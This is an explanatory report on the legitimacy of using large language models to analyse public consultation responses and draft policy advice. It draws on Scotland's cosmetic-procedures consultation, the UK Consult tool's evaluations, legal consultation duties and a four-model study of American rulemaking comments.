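# Can AI systems legitimately run public consultations and write policy advice?

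## What consultation and policy advice are for, and what makes them legitimate

In a public consultation, a public body invites views on a proposal before it decides. Policy advice is the analysis, options and recommendations given to whoever makes the decision, usually by civil servants but sometimes by consultants or expert committees. The two are linked because officials turn the replies to a consultation into advice for a minister. Governments in several countries now use artificial intelligence for parts of this work, mostly large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can read, sort, summarize and write it. Officials use them to group thousands of replies by topic, to run discussions among citizens, and to draft rules and reports.

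Whether governments may legitimately use AI for consultations and policy advice is a different question from whether the software works. A legitimate public decision is one that people have reason to accept even when they disagree with it. A beautician who loses income because of a new safety law has some reason to accept the law if officials considered the beautician's objection and explained why they rejected it. If nobody considered the objection, that reason is much weaker, even if the law is sensible.

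### One proposal, from paper to Act

The work between a government's first idea and its decision breaks down into nine tasks, and AI can enter at every one of them.

| Task | What it involves | Where AI can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Framing questions | Choosing which options to put to the public, and in what words | Drafting questions and testing them for ambiguity |
| Collecting submissions | Running the web form and the meetings | Transcribing or steering discussions; writing submissions for respondents |
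| Sorting | Assigning each submission to one or more topics or arguments (theme coding) | Proposing the themes and doing the assigning |
| Counting | Adding up answers and themes | Hardly needed, though totals for themes are only as good as the sorting |
| Summarizing | Describing what people argued | Writing the summary |
| Weighing | Judging how much each argument should matter | Scoring or ranking arguments |
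| Recommending | Setting out options and preferring one | Drafting the advice |
| Giving reasons | Explaining the choice, including to those who lost | Drafting the explanation |
| Deciding | Choosing, and answering for the choice | Technically possible, since a model will pick an option if asked |

Scotland's regulation of Botox, fillers and similar treatments publicly illustrates most of these tasks, and an LLM was used partway through the process. According to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*, 98% of respondents to a first consultation in 2020 agreed that the sector needed more regulation. That settled very little about what the rules should be. In December 2024 the government proposed a detailed scheme in *Regulation of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*. The mildest treatments, Group 1, would need licensed premises and a licensed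 practitioner. Group 2 treatments, which included Botox, would move into clinics regulated by Healthcare Improvement Scotland, where trained practitioners without a healthcare background could perform them under a healthcare professional's supervision. Only healthcare professionals could perform Group 3 treatments.

The framing of one question, on age limits, was slightly wrong because its layout stopped respondents from choosing the same age for all three groups. Officials corrected the layout during the consultation and sent the new version to people who had already replied. The most popular answer was 18 for every group. The first layout had ruled that answer out, and careful analysis afterwards could not have recovered it.

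The consultation ran for eight weeks and drew 2,207 submissions, 2,075 from individuals and 132 from organizations. Officials also held two events for 71 practitioners without a healthcare background. They acknowledged that they had heard less from this group while drawing up the proposals.

The Scottish Government used AI at the sorting stage. It ran the free-text answers through Consult, a tool from the UK government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence that had not been used on a live consultation before. Consult generated a long list of themes for each question. Policy staff then merged, split and added themes, and sometimes kept an uncommon one because they thought it important. Consult assigned each answer to themes on the final list, and a member of the team then read every response and corrected the assignments that looked wrong. The Scottish Government wanted to save staff time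 and the cost of an outside contractor. It described no use of AI in the weighing or in the choice of policy.

Revised proposals followed in June 2025, then a Bill. In SPICe's *Non-surgical procedure regulation* (2025), researchers at the Scottish Parliament compared the Bill with the consultation and found that it no longer included the three formal groups or the detailed training requirements. Ministers would set the training requirements later, through regulations that need Parliament's approval. The Scottish Parliament passed the *Non-surgical Procedures and Functions of Medical Reviewers (Scotland) Act 2026* on 17 March 2026, and it received Royal Assent on 12 May. The Act bans the procedures it covers for anyone under 18 and outside specified premises. Respondents had therefore commented on some details that the Act left to be decided later.

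### Why the numbers do not decide

The Scottish Government reported that 62% of those who answered wanted only healthcare professionals to inject Botox, while 15% chose the government's own Group 2 option, which allows other practitioners to inject it under supervision. If the consultation had been a referendum, practitioners without a healthcare background would have been barred from injecting Botox, but the government kept Group 2. It reasoned that the risk lay mainly in the substance and in the decision to go ahead, both of which a supervising professional could handle, and that a practitioner from another background could learn to give the injection.

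The Scottish Government overrode majorities on other questions too. Respondents opposed, by 1,264 to 622, exempting practitioners of mild treatments in regulated clinics from needing their own licence. The government kept the proposed exemption because existing regulations already require those clinics to employ qualified staff, and a licence would duplicate that oversight. 53% wanted no licences granted to mobile treatment vans anywhere, but ministers let local authorities decide, out of concern for islands and rural areas.

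All of this is proper, because a consultation is not a vote. Respondents select themselves. Of the 2,207 respondents, 24% worked in the regulated, clinical part of the trade and 17% in the unregulated part. In the unregulated group, 47% thought that licensed premises were good enough for injectable treatments, against 12% in the regulated group. If twice as many salon workers had replied, the overall percentages would have shifted without any change in the dangers of Botox. The Consultation Guru blog post *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) points out that analysing responses more accurately, as better software might, does not make the respondents representative.

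The other reason is that arguments differ in quality, and one good argument can outweigh many signatures. For example, the consultation paper put electrocautery, which uses heat to remove small blemishes, in Group 3, and 58% of respondents agreed. Practitioners objected that it closely resembled electrolysis, which councils already license. The revised proposals moved electrocautery to Group 1. The government did not state its reason for this move, so we can only infer that the objection influenced it, but it is hard to see how the head count could have led to the same result.

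If the number of responses on each side does not bind officials, they can listen only to the arguments they like and claim to have weighed them all. The main protection is the duty to give reasons, which lets a salon owner or a doctor examine the case for supervised Botox and challenge it. That protection only works if the arguments reach the officials who weigh them. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) argues that, in American agencies, the way a model categorizes comments affects what policymakers see and which arguments they notice. An accurate list of themes may still put the best objection on its last page if it is ordered by frequency.

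### The legal minimum in England and the United States

English law has no general duty to consult. As Kumar-Banerjee (2026), in *Policy Squared?*, explains, the duty arises where a statute imposes it, where a public body has clearly promised to consult, where it has an established practice of doing so, or where failing to consult would be conspicuously unfair. Once the duty exists, four requirements govern how the body must go about it. They come from a case about Brent council's decision to close two schools. The judge accepted the four requirements from the claimants' barrister, Stephen Sedley, and quashed the decision, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Consultation duty gets to the Supreme Court* (2014) recounts. Lawyers call them the Gunning principles, after the claimant:

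1. The body must consult while its proposal is still at a formative stage.
2. It must give enough information and reasons for people to consider the proposal intelligently and respond.
3. It must allow adequate time for both.
4. It must conscientiously take the product of the consultation into account when it makes the final decision.

Breaching the Gunning requirements usually makes a consultation unlawful, and a court may then quash the resulting decision, according to the Legal Action Group, a British legal charity. But the requirements don't apply to every request for views. The Administrative Court Blog's *Seeking views on “sufficiently crystallised” proposals will not always engage Gunning requirements* (2025) describes a Court of Appeal ruling that a public authority can voluntarily ask an interested party about a fairly developed proposal without necessarily starting a formal consultation.

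The UK Supreme Court endorsed the four principles in *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014). Haringey council had lost part of its central funding for council tax relief and asked residents how to share out the resulting cut. It did not mention that it could instead raise council tax, trim services or draw on reserves. The court held the consultation unlawful, although it declined to order a new one. Only about 20 of the 1,287 responses alluded to other ways of covering the shortfall, which the court treated as a sign that the council had not properly informed people. Anyone summarizing the responses by frequency could reasonably have left out those 20, which were under 2% of the total, even though they pointed to the legal defect.

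The judges in *Moseley* also differed over what consultation is for. Lord Wilson rested the duty on procedural fairness to the people concerned, while Lord Reed thought this particular statute aimed at public participation in the council's decision. The difference matters for AI. On the fairness view, each person has a claim to proper consideration, so a lost submission wrongs somebody even if a hundred others made the same point. If the aim is participation, a summary that preserves every argument but loses track of individuals looks less troubling. Under either view, somebody must conscientiously consider the submissions, and the courts have had to rule on who must read them.

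The American equivalent is notice-and-comment rulemaking, which rests on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. A federal agency that wants to make a binding rule must normally publish notice of the proposal and let anyone interested submit comments, which can be written data, views or arguments. It must then consider the relevant material and publish a statement of the rule's basis and purpose. Courts have added that the agency must answer the significant comments. Significance depends on content, so the agency may have to answer one engineer who finds an error in its cost model, but may need only a line to address ten thousand copies of a form letter with no argument in it. The comments and the agency's responses go into the administrative record, which Najera and colleagues describe as the formal evidence on which the final rule must stand. Misreading a comment can therefore weaken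 the rule legally.

### Three sources of legitimacy

Meeting the legal minimum does not make a decision fully legitimate, and political scientists usually consider three further sources of legitimacy. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from who had a say, from output legitimacy, which comes from how well the result serves people. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which comes from a process that is competent, accountable, transparent and open to those it affects. In Scotland, input legitimacy depends on the mix of clinicians, salon workers and members of the public who replied, and throughput legitimacy depends on how their answers are read and checked. Output legitimacy will depend on whether fewer people come to harm, at a bearable cost to businesses.

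Schmidt argued that throughput differs from the other two. A government can sometimes make up for thin participation with good results, or for poor results with a strong mandate. A well-run process does not make a policy legitimate if it lacks both a mandate and good results, but a corrupt or opaque process can discredit a policy that would otherwise be legitimate. Most government uses of AI in consultation affect throughput, so they can damage a policy's legitimacy more than they can add to it.

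British ministers currently rely mainly on the other two. In the UK Government's *The Simplification and Agency of Government* (2026), a letter to all ministers dated 7 September, three senior ministers complained of an "industry of dither and delay". They told colleagues to hold a formal consultation only where statute requires it, where not holding one would be conspicuously unfair, or where ministers see a good case for it. They appealed to the government's majority in the House of Commons (input) and to the delivery of promised change (output). Advice should inform decisions, they wrote, but those decisions are "ultimately reached by those elected and empowered to choose." Three days later, the Cabinet Office announced in *‘Box-ticking’ consultations scrapped to speed up delivery* (2026) that an AI tool had found around 7,000 consultation duties in the statute book, and the government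 wants to repeal many of them.

The complaint has some merit. In the same announcement, the government blamed duplicate consultations for a seven-year delay in adding folic acid to flour, a measure that respondents overwhelmingly supported. The Consultation Institute, a British professional body, agrees that consultations with no effect on the decision should end, but in *What replaces consultation by default?* it objects that the government is removing the safeguard before defining the replacement. AI analysis could shorten the delays that ministers complain of, since some of that time is spent reading responses, but it would not fix consultations on questions the government has already decided.

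Perceived legitimacy is whether people regard a process as fair and acceptable, which researchers measure with surveys. People may accept a process that is not legitimate or distrust one that is. A Haringey resident could have filled in the questionnaire and felt properly consulted without knowing what the council had left out. In Scotland, some respondents suspected a bias against practitioners without healthcare training, and knowing that officials read every response would not by itself have reassured them. A survey in which participants like an AI-run process is therefore evidence that they accept it, but it cannot show that the process treated their views properly, because participants can seldom check this.

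### How an LLM writes a summary

An LLM handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The software gives it an instruction and the submissions. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software selects one, usually among the most likely, and adds it to the text. This cycle repeats until the summary is complete. Developers train the models further so that the likely continuation is also usually accurate and useful. But the cycle itself doesn't keep track of which submissions have been covered or link each new sentence to the people who supposedly expressed the view.

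A two-page summary of 2,207 submissions must omit nearly everything, and unless the instruction specifies otherwise, the model is more likely to keep a point that recurs than one that a single person made. If the submissions exceed what the model can take in at once, the software may split them into batches, have the model summarize each batch and then have it summarize the summaries. A point made in only one submission then has to be kept in every round to reach the final summary. The model can also invent points, for a related reason. Concern about costs to small businesses is so common in consultations that a sentence reporting it may be a highly probable continuation even if nobody raised it. The model can write "most" in the same way, without any count to support it.

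People who summarize also forget things and write "most" loosely. For both people and models, it helps to keep the counting separate from the writing and to cite the submissions behind each claim so that readers can trace it. Consult's designers gave the model a narrower job than free summary. It proposes themes and assigns answers to them, which people can also do, so their results can be compared with the model's.

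## The UK government's Consult tool: how its sorting compares with that of human reviewers

Since the Scottish consultation, the Incubator for AI, a team in the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), has tried Consult on much larger exercises and published evaluations that compare its sorting with people's. Consult scored well, but the strength of that evidence depends mainly on what the human reviewers could see while they worked.

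### From written answers to a dashboard

The Incubator has released the code in two parts. ThemeFinder passes the text to an LLM, and Consult is the application in which officials edit and explore the results. DSIT's *Consult*, the tool's transparency record, sets out most of the process:

1. The software adds background from the consultation paper to each question, so that the model has some context.
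2. The model labels each answer as for or against the proposal.
3. The software batches the answers by that label, and the model lists the themes it finds in each batch.
4. The model merges overlapping themes and rewords them neutrally, so that a theme doesn't imply support or opposition.
5. Officials edit the list and approve it.
6. The model assigns each answer to any number of the approved themes, including none, and gives a reason.
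7. Officials use a dashboard to see how often each theme occurs and to open the answers behind it.

Step 3 has the advantage of covering every answer. Teams that work by hand usually draw up their themes from a subset, so an argument missing from that subset may never get its own theme.

Step 5 was the hard part in Scotland. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports that the officials compared a short list of themes with a longer one and read sample answers for each theme. Three samples per theme were too few to judge by, so the engineers raised the number to ten. The officials split a theme about "all protected characteristics" (the grounds on which equality law forbids discrimination) into one theme per characteristic, because they knew they would need the detail later. They found each round of editing as difficult as the last, and worried that they had to get the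 list perfect because they couldn't change it after approving it.

### What an F1 score measures

Evaluators compare the tool's labels with a reviewer's by means of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the tool's labels that the reviewer also chose. Recall is the share of the reviewer's labels that the tool found. A tool that ticked every theme for every answer would have perfect recall and terrible precision, so the F1 score combines the two in a way that stays low if either is low:

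F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose three people answer a question about who should inject Botox.

| Answer | Reviewer's themes | Tool's themes | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety, cost | Safety | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Training | Training, safety | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | Training | Training | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average is 0.78. The Incubator calculates its scores the same way, answer by answer, and leaves out answers to which neither the reviewer nor the tool gave a theme. Swapping the reviewer and the tool would not change F1, so evaluators can also use it to compare two people without deciding which is right.

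In this example, the tool missed the only person who mentioned cost, so anyone reading its totals would conclude that nobody had raised it. Yet the example's score of 0.78 is slightly better than the tool's score in Scotland.

### Who checked what

The evaluations count answers to single questions, so one submission can appear in them several times. The main tests differed a lot in design.

| Test | Who checked | Answers checked | Saw the tool's labels first? | Tool and reviewer | Two reviewers |
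|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past consultation, November 2024 | Two policy advisers and a supervisor | 200 for each of three questions | Apparently not | 62% identical | 62% identical |
| Cosmetic procedures, March 2025 | Six officials, one per answer | All | Yes | F1 0.76; 60% identical | Not measured |
| Water regulation, April 2025 | Two groups of experts | A sample | Yes | F1 0.79 and 0.82; 64–69% identical | F1 0.74; 55% identical |
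| Disability benefits, August 2025 | 125 reviewers | 17,000 by two people, 70,738 by one | Yes | F1 0.816; 73% identical | F1 0.710; 65% identical |

The score across Scotland's six open questions was 0.76, which Makinson and colleagues called generally good, though they acknowledged that no agreed threshold exists. They gave more weight to the ranking of themes, reasoning that policymakers care which concerns are most common, not whether 220 or 300 people raised one. Most themes moved by about one place or less after the reviewers' corrections, though on two questions one theme moved five places out of sixteen.

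DSIT's *Government-built "Humphrey" AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* (2025) reported "nearly identical results". That description is generous, because corrections changed the most common concern on the question that Makinson and colleagues chose as their illustration. The tool put theme A first with 318 answers and theme B second with 277. After the corrections, theme B led by 329 to 250, though the same themes made up the top three.

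The best-known figures come from the water test, which used responses to a call for evidence on water regulation in England and Wales. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts needed 22 hours to check the results. The Independent Water Commission (2025) reported 50,114 responses, of which 48,345 came through four campaigns and only 1,605 through its own online questionnaire. It considered two of the campaigns separately because they did not follow its questions.

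Many water companies, regulators and charities sent long documents in their own format, and policy experts read each of these individually. The responses that went through the tool therefore came mostly from members of the public. The commission divided the responses this way because of their format, and its staff used the tool only to support their own analysis. Still, if consultation is a matter of fairness to each person, as Lord Wilson held in the Haringey case, a resident might reasonably ask why an expert read Thames Water's response individually while a tool sorted theirs.

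The government also announced that Consult had agreed with one or both groups of experts on almost 83% of answers, while the groups agreed with each other on only 55%. This comparison is unfair because Consult could match either group, while each group could match only the other. The Incubator for AI's list of publications, *Insights*, gives the like-for-like figures as 64% to 69%.

### Matching people and being right

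The Incubator for AI's case for relying on Consult is roughly that sorting is subjective, so no single set of labels is correct. On this view, the tool sorts as well as a person if it matches a reviewer at least as well as two reviewers match each other. The Incubator's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), which covers the disability benefits consultation, concludes that the tool performs "at minimum" as well as a human process.

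Departments already rely on a single official or contractor to label most answers, and that person's labels can also be disputed. In the November 2024 test, the two advisers made clerical mistakes in 29 of 1,200 cases (skipping an answer, misplacing a label or breaking the method), and the tool made none.

But the same test shows that the inference doesn't hold. Two advisers labelled answers from a past consultation, and a senior adviser supplied the labels they considered correct. The tool matched the senior adviser on 62% of answers, and the two advisers matched each other on 62%, so the tool passes by the Incubator's criterion. Yet the advisers matched the senior adviser on 70% to 73%. Two people can often disagree with each other and both be right more often than the tool if they make mistakes on different answers. The transparency record names the model as GPT-4o, which is now several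 generations old. A current model might well close the gap, but matching the advisers' rate of agreement with each other still wouldn't show that it was as accurate as they were.

Another problem with the later tests is that reviewers started with the tool's labels on the screen and changed the ones they disagreed with. If two reviewers each independently keep the tool's labels on two-thirds of answers and never make the same change, each matches the tool on 67% of answers, but they match each other only on the 44% where both kept the labels. The tool's agreement with reviewers would then exceed the human benchmark, which is the reviewers' agreement with each other, whether they kept the labels because the labels were right or because the reviewers were tired.

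In the water consultation, one group of reviewers matched the tool on 64% of answers, the other on 69%, and at least one of them on 83%, so both matched it on about 50%. The groups matched each other on 55%, so both chose the same labels and differed from the tool on only about 5%. This can be reassuring, since a glaring mistake should lead both groups to the same correction. But it may also mean that people working quickly don't correct much. The median check took 23 seconds in Scotland and 19 seconds in the benefits test.

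The benefits evaluation's headline comparison uses the score between human reviewers from a first phase (0.710) and the tool's score from a second (0.816), after policy experts had given more feedback on the themes. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a better list of themes, which would have helped two human reviewers as well.

An annex to the same evaluation reports a separate test that the Incubator ran on answers from a campaign, including replies to a question about how losing a disability benefit would affect the respondent's life. In the first phase, the tool scored 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In the second phase, with a single reviewer, it scored 0.86. The Incubator called the results encouraging but did not explain why the score had nearly doubled. A measure that can change this much between phases partly reflects the conditions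 of the review. Having two people label a few hundred answers before they see the tool's labels would show how much, with little effort.

Even a perfectly fair average would not show whether the errors cancel out. Six officials who each understand theme A a little differently will overcount it in some answers and undercount it in others. A single model is more likely to err in the same direction throughout. On the Scottish question above, theme A accounted for 84 of the 148 labels reviewers removed, and theme B for 70 of the 216 they added. Makinson and colleagues see this concentration as useful, because staff can spot a troublesome theme early and correct it. They are probably right, provided someone still checks enough answers to notice the problem.

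### Missing themes and overlooked groups

The F1 score compares the tool's selections with the reviewer's when both choose from the same list. If an argument is missing from that list, neither can select it, but the score may still be high.

The Scottish evaluation partly got around this by including an "Other" label for reasons that no theme covered. Reviewers used it 793 times and the tool 47 times. Reviewers sometimes used it by mistake or to record general opposition, but they also used it for arguments that had no theme. The officials later concluded that Consult's original long list, before it was shortened, had contained most of these arguments, and that they should have changed the AI's themes less. The tool was much better at finding themes than at flagging, when it assigned answers, reasons that the shortened list didn't cover.

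Errors involving a second label, "No Reason Given", may be the worst kind. The tool used the label 1,086 times and the reviewers 723 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given". In these roughly 250 answers, the tool recorded no reason but a person found something worth recording. This is worse for the respondent than being filed under a slightly wrong theme, because an official who filters the dashboard by theme will never see the argument.

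In the benefits test, reviewers chose "None of the above" for 4.5% of answers, and the Incubator took this as reassurance that the list had missed no common theme. That seems correct, but 4.5% of 70,738 is nearly 3,200 answers, and a rare argument would be among them. The evaluators also left themes below 5% out of their ranking test, since small changes in a small count can move a theme several places. The ranking test would therefore have excluded a theme as rare as the replies that pointed to the legal defect in the Haringey case.

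Such omissions would be tolerable if theme rankings were "the key driver of policy recommendations", as Makinson and colleagues described them. But in this consultation, the Scottish Government overrode the most popular answer on Botox. If officials are supposed to weigh arguments, stable rankings are only limited evidence that the omissions are harmless.

Research in another field suggests what kind of theme a model may miss. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), human researchers identified nine themes and two versions of GPT-4o identified six each. A third of the human themes appeared in neither model's set. The researchers focused on emotional distress and personal context, while the models' themes were more about systems and procedures. The comparison was small and used an old model, so the results may not generalize far. But a similar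 gap could matter in a consultation on disability benefits, where many answers describe distress and personal circumstances.

An average can also hide errors that fall on one group of people. A tool that scored 0.84 on 95% of answers and 0.40 on the other 5% would average about 0.82, almost exactly the score in the benefits test. The Incubator checked for this by comparing respondents who reported a disability or health condition with those who didn't. The F1 scores were 0.819 and 0.815. The rate of "None of the above" was 4.4% in both groups and 5.8% among people who preferred not to say.

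This is decent evidence about the one characteristic the Incubator tested, although the reviewers had again seen the tool's labels. An earlier test on artificial answers also found that spelling and grammar mistakes did little harm to the list of themes. Neither test shows whether the tool does worse for particular groups, such as people with learning disabilities, because the broad category mixes their answers with those of everyone else in it.

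### The Department for Transport's tool and the claimed savings

The Department for Transport built its own system, the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT), with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Google, whose cloud platform CAT runs on, says the department runs about 55 consultations a year, which often generate more than 100,000 free-text responses. CAT follows the same broad plan as Consult, but Highways Magazine reports that it finds themes using an ensemble of several LLMs. This might catch themes that a single model misses, since different models sort the same comments differently, but it won't catch an argument that all of them miss.

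Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* describes checks by both humans and LLMs. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool v1.0 evaluation* shows that the two organizations that developed CAT also evaluated it, against human benchmarks. The Incubator also evaluates its own tool, Consult. This is normal for software under development, and the Incubator has been fairly open about weak results, but an outside test would help a department decide whether to trust either tool.

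The savings claims vary enormously, mostly because they refer to different things:

| Claim | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 400 times cheaper | DSIT's transparency record | Labelling the sample in the November 2024 test: three minutes for the tool, six hours for people |
| £20 million and 75,000 working days a year | DSIT's press release | Staff time spent on analysis across about 500 consultations |
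| 50–70% of cost and time | Department for Transport, on CAT | The entire process of responding to a medium-sized consultation |
| Up to £4 million a year | Department for Transport, on CAT | Staff time that the department can put to other uses |

The first claim has been taken furthest out of context. The test measured only the labelling, and left out the editing of themes that Scottish officials found so laborious. But the product page, Incubator for AI's *Consult*, compares the tool with "existing methods", which cost up to £100,000 per consultation, so a reader could easily conclude that a £100,000 job now costs £250. Even in the water exercise, the checking probably cost more than the computing. DSIT's figures imply a staff cost of about £270 a day, so 22 hours of experts' time would cost roughly £800, compared with £240 for the tool.

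The Incubator describes the £20 million as the estimated total spent on analysis, which the tool could significantly reduce, but DSIT's press release presents it as the cost of the time that the tool could save. Both descriptions can be correct only if people no longer do any of the analysis.

The Department for Transport's estimate for the whole process, reported by Huseyin (2026) in *DfT aims to save up to 70% by using AI*, is more useful to a manager. The estimated saving is also much smaller than a 400-fold reduction, presumably because people still have to write the response. Highways Magazine notes that the department's earlier research found public concern that such efficiencies would eventually lead to job losses.

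### Use and disclosure by late 2026

The UK government reported that Consult had supported 38 live consultations in ten departments as of early December 2026. The government plans to offer the tool to all central departments from 2027, subject to further testing. In September, the Incubator was still turning new consultations away and running a waiting list.

The government says that using Consult on those 38 consultations saved "tens of thousands" of administrative hours. Incubator for AI's *Building a Better Britain with AI* puts the figure at 200,000. DSIT's estimate of 75,000 days for 500 consultations is about 1,100 hours each, or about 42,000 hours for 38. For the higher figure to be right, these consultations would have to be nearly five times as laborious as the average. That is possible if departments used the tool mainly on their largest consultations.

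Published evaluations have not kept pace with this use. The Incubator's list of publications, which runs to June 2026, includes evaluations of four live exercises but nothing on Consult's accuracy after September 2025. The latest evaluation covered a call for evidence on digital inclusion that received 800 responses. The tool helped staff find the main themes sooner, but they still had to read every response to write the report. The government told respondents in its *Digital Inclusion Action Plan* that both people and AI tools had reviewed every response to each question.

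In May 2025 DSIT announced that departments would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials reviewing each response individually. Officials would instead check the themes and use the dashboard to explore how responses had been sorted. The Scottish reviewers also wanted to move towards this approach, but said they would first need more confidence in the labels.

Nesta, a British innovation charity, ran 18 sessions in which 144 members of the public discussed Consult, and found that people generally expected it to be beneficial. According to the Incubator, participants welcomed the human oversight and liked that the tool supported human judgement without replacing it. Their approval may not extend to a tool whose labels mostly go unread.

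In its transparency record for Consult, DSIT names the model, explains each step, publishes the unflattering results of the November 2024 test and warns that the model may misread specialist language. The record gives much less information about the tool's use than about its design. It dates from 14 May 2025, the day DSIT announced the first live trial, and describes Consult as "pre-deployment", with a limited number of test users. It lists no later update.

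According to the record, there is no appeals process because the tool makes no decisions, and each department handles complaints. To complain, a respondent whose argument was sorted under "No Reason Given" would first have to find out that this had happened. DSIT also acknowledges unresolved legal concerns about using AI while ensuring that officials appropriately read and consider all responses, and says it is working through them with government lawyers.

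## Four models reading the same American comments, and a European attempt to make the reading checkable

The UK evaluations of Consult compared one model with human reviewers. A department also has to choose which model to use, and two models that match human reviewers equally well can still sort the same submissions differently. Najera and colleagues tested this by giving four LLMs the comments on an American food-assistance rule. The models identified very accurately whether a commenter supported the rule, but their explanations of why seldom matched.

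### One rule, four models

The rule concerned the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps Americans on low incomes buy food. The US Department of Agriculture proposed requiring shops that accepted SNAP benefits to stock more nutritious food. The proposal affected about 260,000 shops and 47 million recipients at the time. Supporters wrote about diet and health, while opponents wrote about shelf space, refrigerators and produce that would spoil.

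Najera and colleagues collected 1,260 comments and ran two experiments. In the open experiment, each model recorded whether a comment supported or opposed the rule and summed up the comment's main argument in a word or two of its own. The researchers tried five wordings of the instruction, including one that was as short as possible and one that told the model to act as a senior federal policy analyst. In the list experiment, the models chose the main argument from 17 categories, and each model went through the comments ten times. The categories came from *Arguments Used in Public Comments* (Haynes-Maslow, Andress and colleagues, 2018), an earlier hand analysis of a sample of the same comments.

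Najera and colleagues labelled 150 comments themselves and scored the models against those labels.

| Model | Different labels used (open) | Support or opposition correct (open) | Main argument correct (list) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 232 | 93.5% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 | 237 | 92.7% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 162 | 94.3% | 55% |
| Mistral Medium | 137 | 95.6% | 41% |

Of the four models, Mistral Medium was the best at telling support from opposition and the worst at identifying the argument. An agency that tested only for support and opposition, the easiest thing to score, would have picked the model that most often miscategorized the argument. This mistake is realistic, since the US health department (HHS) has an entry in its list of AI projects, *Using Generative AI for Stance Analysis of Public Comments*, for a tool that detects support and opposition in comments on public health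 rules. The entry lists the documentation of the tool's training and evaluation data as missing or unavailable.

Najera and colleagues also compared the models with one another on all 1,260 comments, using the label each model gave each comment most often across its runs.

| How the four models compared | Open | List |
|---|---|---|
| All four gave the same main argument | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| Two different arguments | 13.9% | 49.0% |
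| Three or four different arguments | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| Disagreed on support or opposition | 6.3% | 8.7% |

### How much of the disagreement is real

Much of the disagreement behind the 1.4% figure is about wording. A convenience store worker objected that a required minimum stock of each product would leave perishable food to spoil. GPT-5.4 labelled the comment "small store burden", Llama and Mistral labelled it "small business impact", and Gemini labelled it "Inventory waste". The first two labels mean nearly the same thing. Gemini's label is about a different problem, and the difference could matter to the agency, which could address waste by relaxing the rule for perishable goods alone.

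Najera and colleagues' own example of deep disagreement is even weaker. The labels for that comment include "Reduced Access", "Access Concerns", "Food Access" and "Access", which most officials would put in one category. The method was supposed to group paraphrases before comparing the models, but this example suggests that it missed many of them.

In a smaller part of the study, the models and a human annotator produced 150 different labels for 40 of the comments over two rounds. Software that groups phrases of similar meaning reduced these to 52, and the researchers then merged them by hand to 34. Merging labels judged to mean the same thing therefore removed more than three-quarters of them. The researchers report that the models still ended up in different groups after the software's merging, so some of the disagreement is real. Nobody knows how far the 1.4% would rise if the researchers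 merged the labels for all 1,260 comments by hand.

The models also worked at different levels of detail. One model's "Access" theme may include another's "Rural Access" without either being wrong. *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026) similarly found that an LLM grouped its labels into fewer, larger themes than a human analyst did. An official who reads only the broad theme may not learn that some commenters live an hour from the nearest shop.

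The list experiment is a fairer test because the models had to copy the category names exactly, so synonyms could not count as disagreement. All four still agreed on less than a third of the comments, partly because the categories overlap. The supporting categories include "Food access", "Access to Healthy Food", "Nutrition", "Health" and one for the relationship between nutrition and health. A comment that better-stocked shops will make poor families healthier could fit almost any of them.

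Another reason is that the models had to choose a single main argument. If a shopkeeper complains about both spoilage and shelf space, two models can read the comment correctly and still choose different arguments. Consult avoids this by allowing several themes per answer. The US Energy Department's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) instead divides each comment letter into passages that express one idea and categorizes them separately.

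But overlapping categories and forced choices affected all four models equally, so they cannot explain why Gemini matched the human labels on 70% of comments and Mistral on 41%. That gap is the study's best evidence that the choice of model matters. It comes from 150 comments labeled by one research team, but 29 points is too large a difference for a few debatable labels to explain.

The percentages for the whole docket (the official file of a rulemaking) are less reliable than the total of 1,260 comments suggests, because 475 of the comments were near-copies of nine campaign letters. In the open experiment, the models fully agreed on only 18 comments, so at least 457 of the copies count as disagreements. More than a third of the reported disagreement therefore comes from copies of nine letters. Najera and colleagues removed duplicates before choosing the 40 comments for closer study, but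 not before calculating the main percentages.

They also warn that this docket was technical and repetitive, so the results may not carry over to more polarized subjects. A fierce dispute might produce a few familiar arguments that every model recognizes, or sarcasm and personal stories that are much harder to classify.

### Sending people to the comments that models dispute

Najera and colleagues propose that agencies run several models instead of looking for the one best model, keep each model's label, and send human readers to the comments on which the models disagree. They call this an Interpretive Audit Pipeline. Averaging the labels would hide the fact that a comment can be read in more than one way, which the human readers need to know.

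They tried part of this on the 40 comments, ten from each of the four kinds of agreement and disagreement in the table. The models and the annotator first labelled every comment independently, each giving a short quotation as evidence. They then gave each model the other models' labels and let it revise its own. The annotator saw the models' labels from both rounds and could also revise.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini each changed nine of their 40 labels, always to something another model had already suggested. Mistral and Llama each changed 17. The annotator changed 21, and nine of those changes introduced an idea that no model had used in the first round. Najera and colleagues take this as a sign that people contribute readings a group of models would miss.

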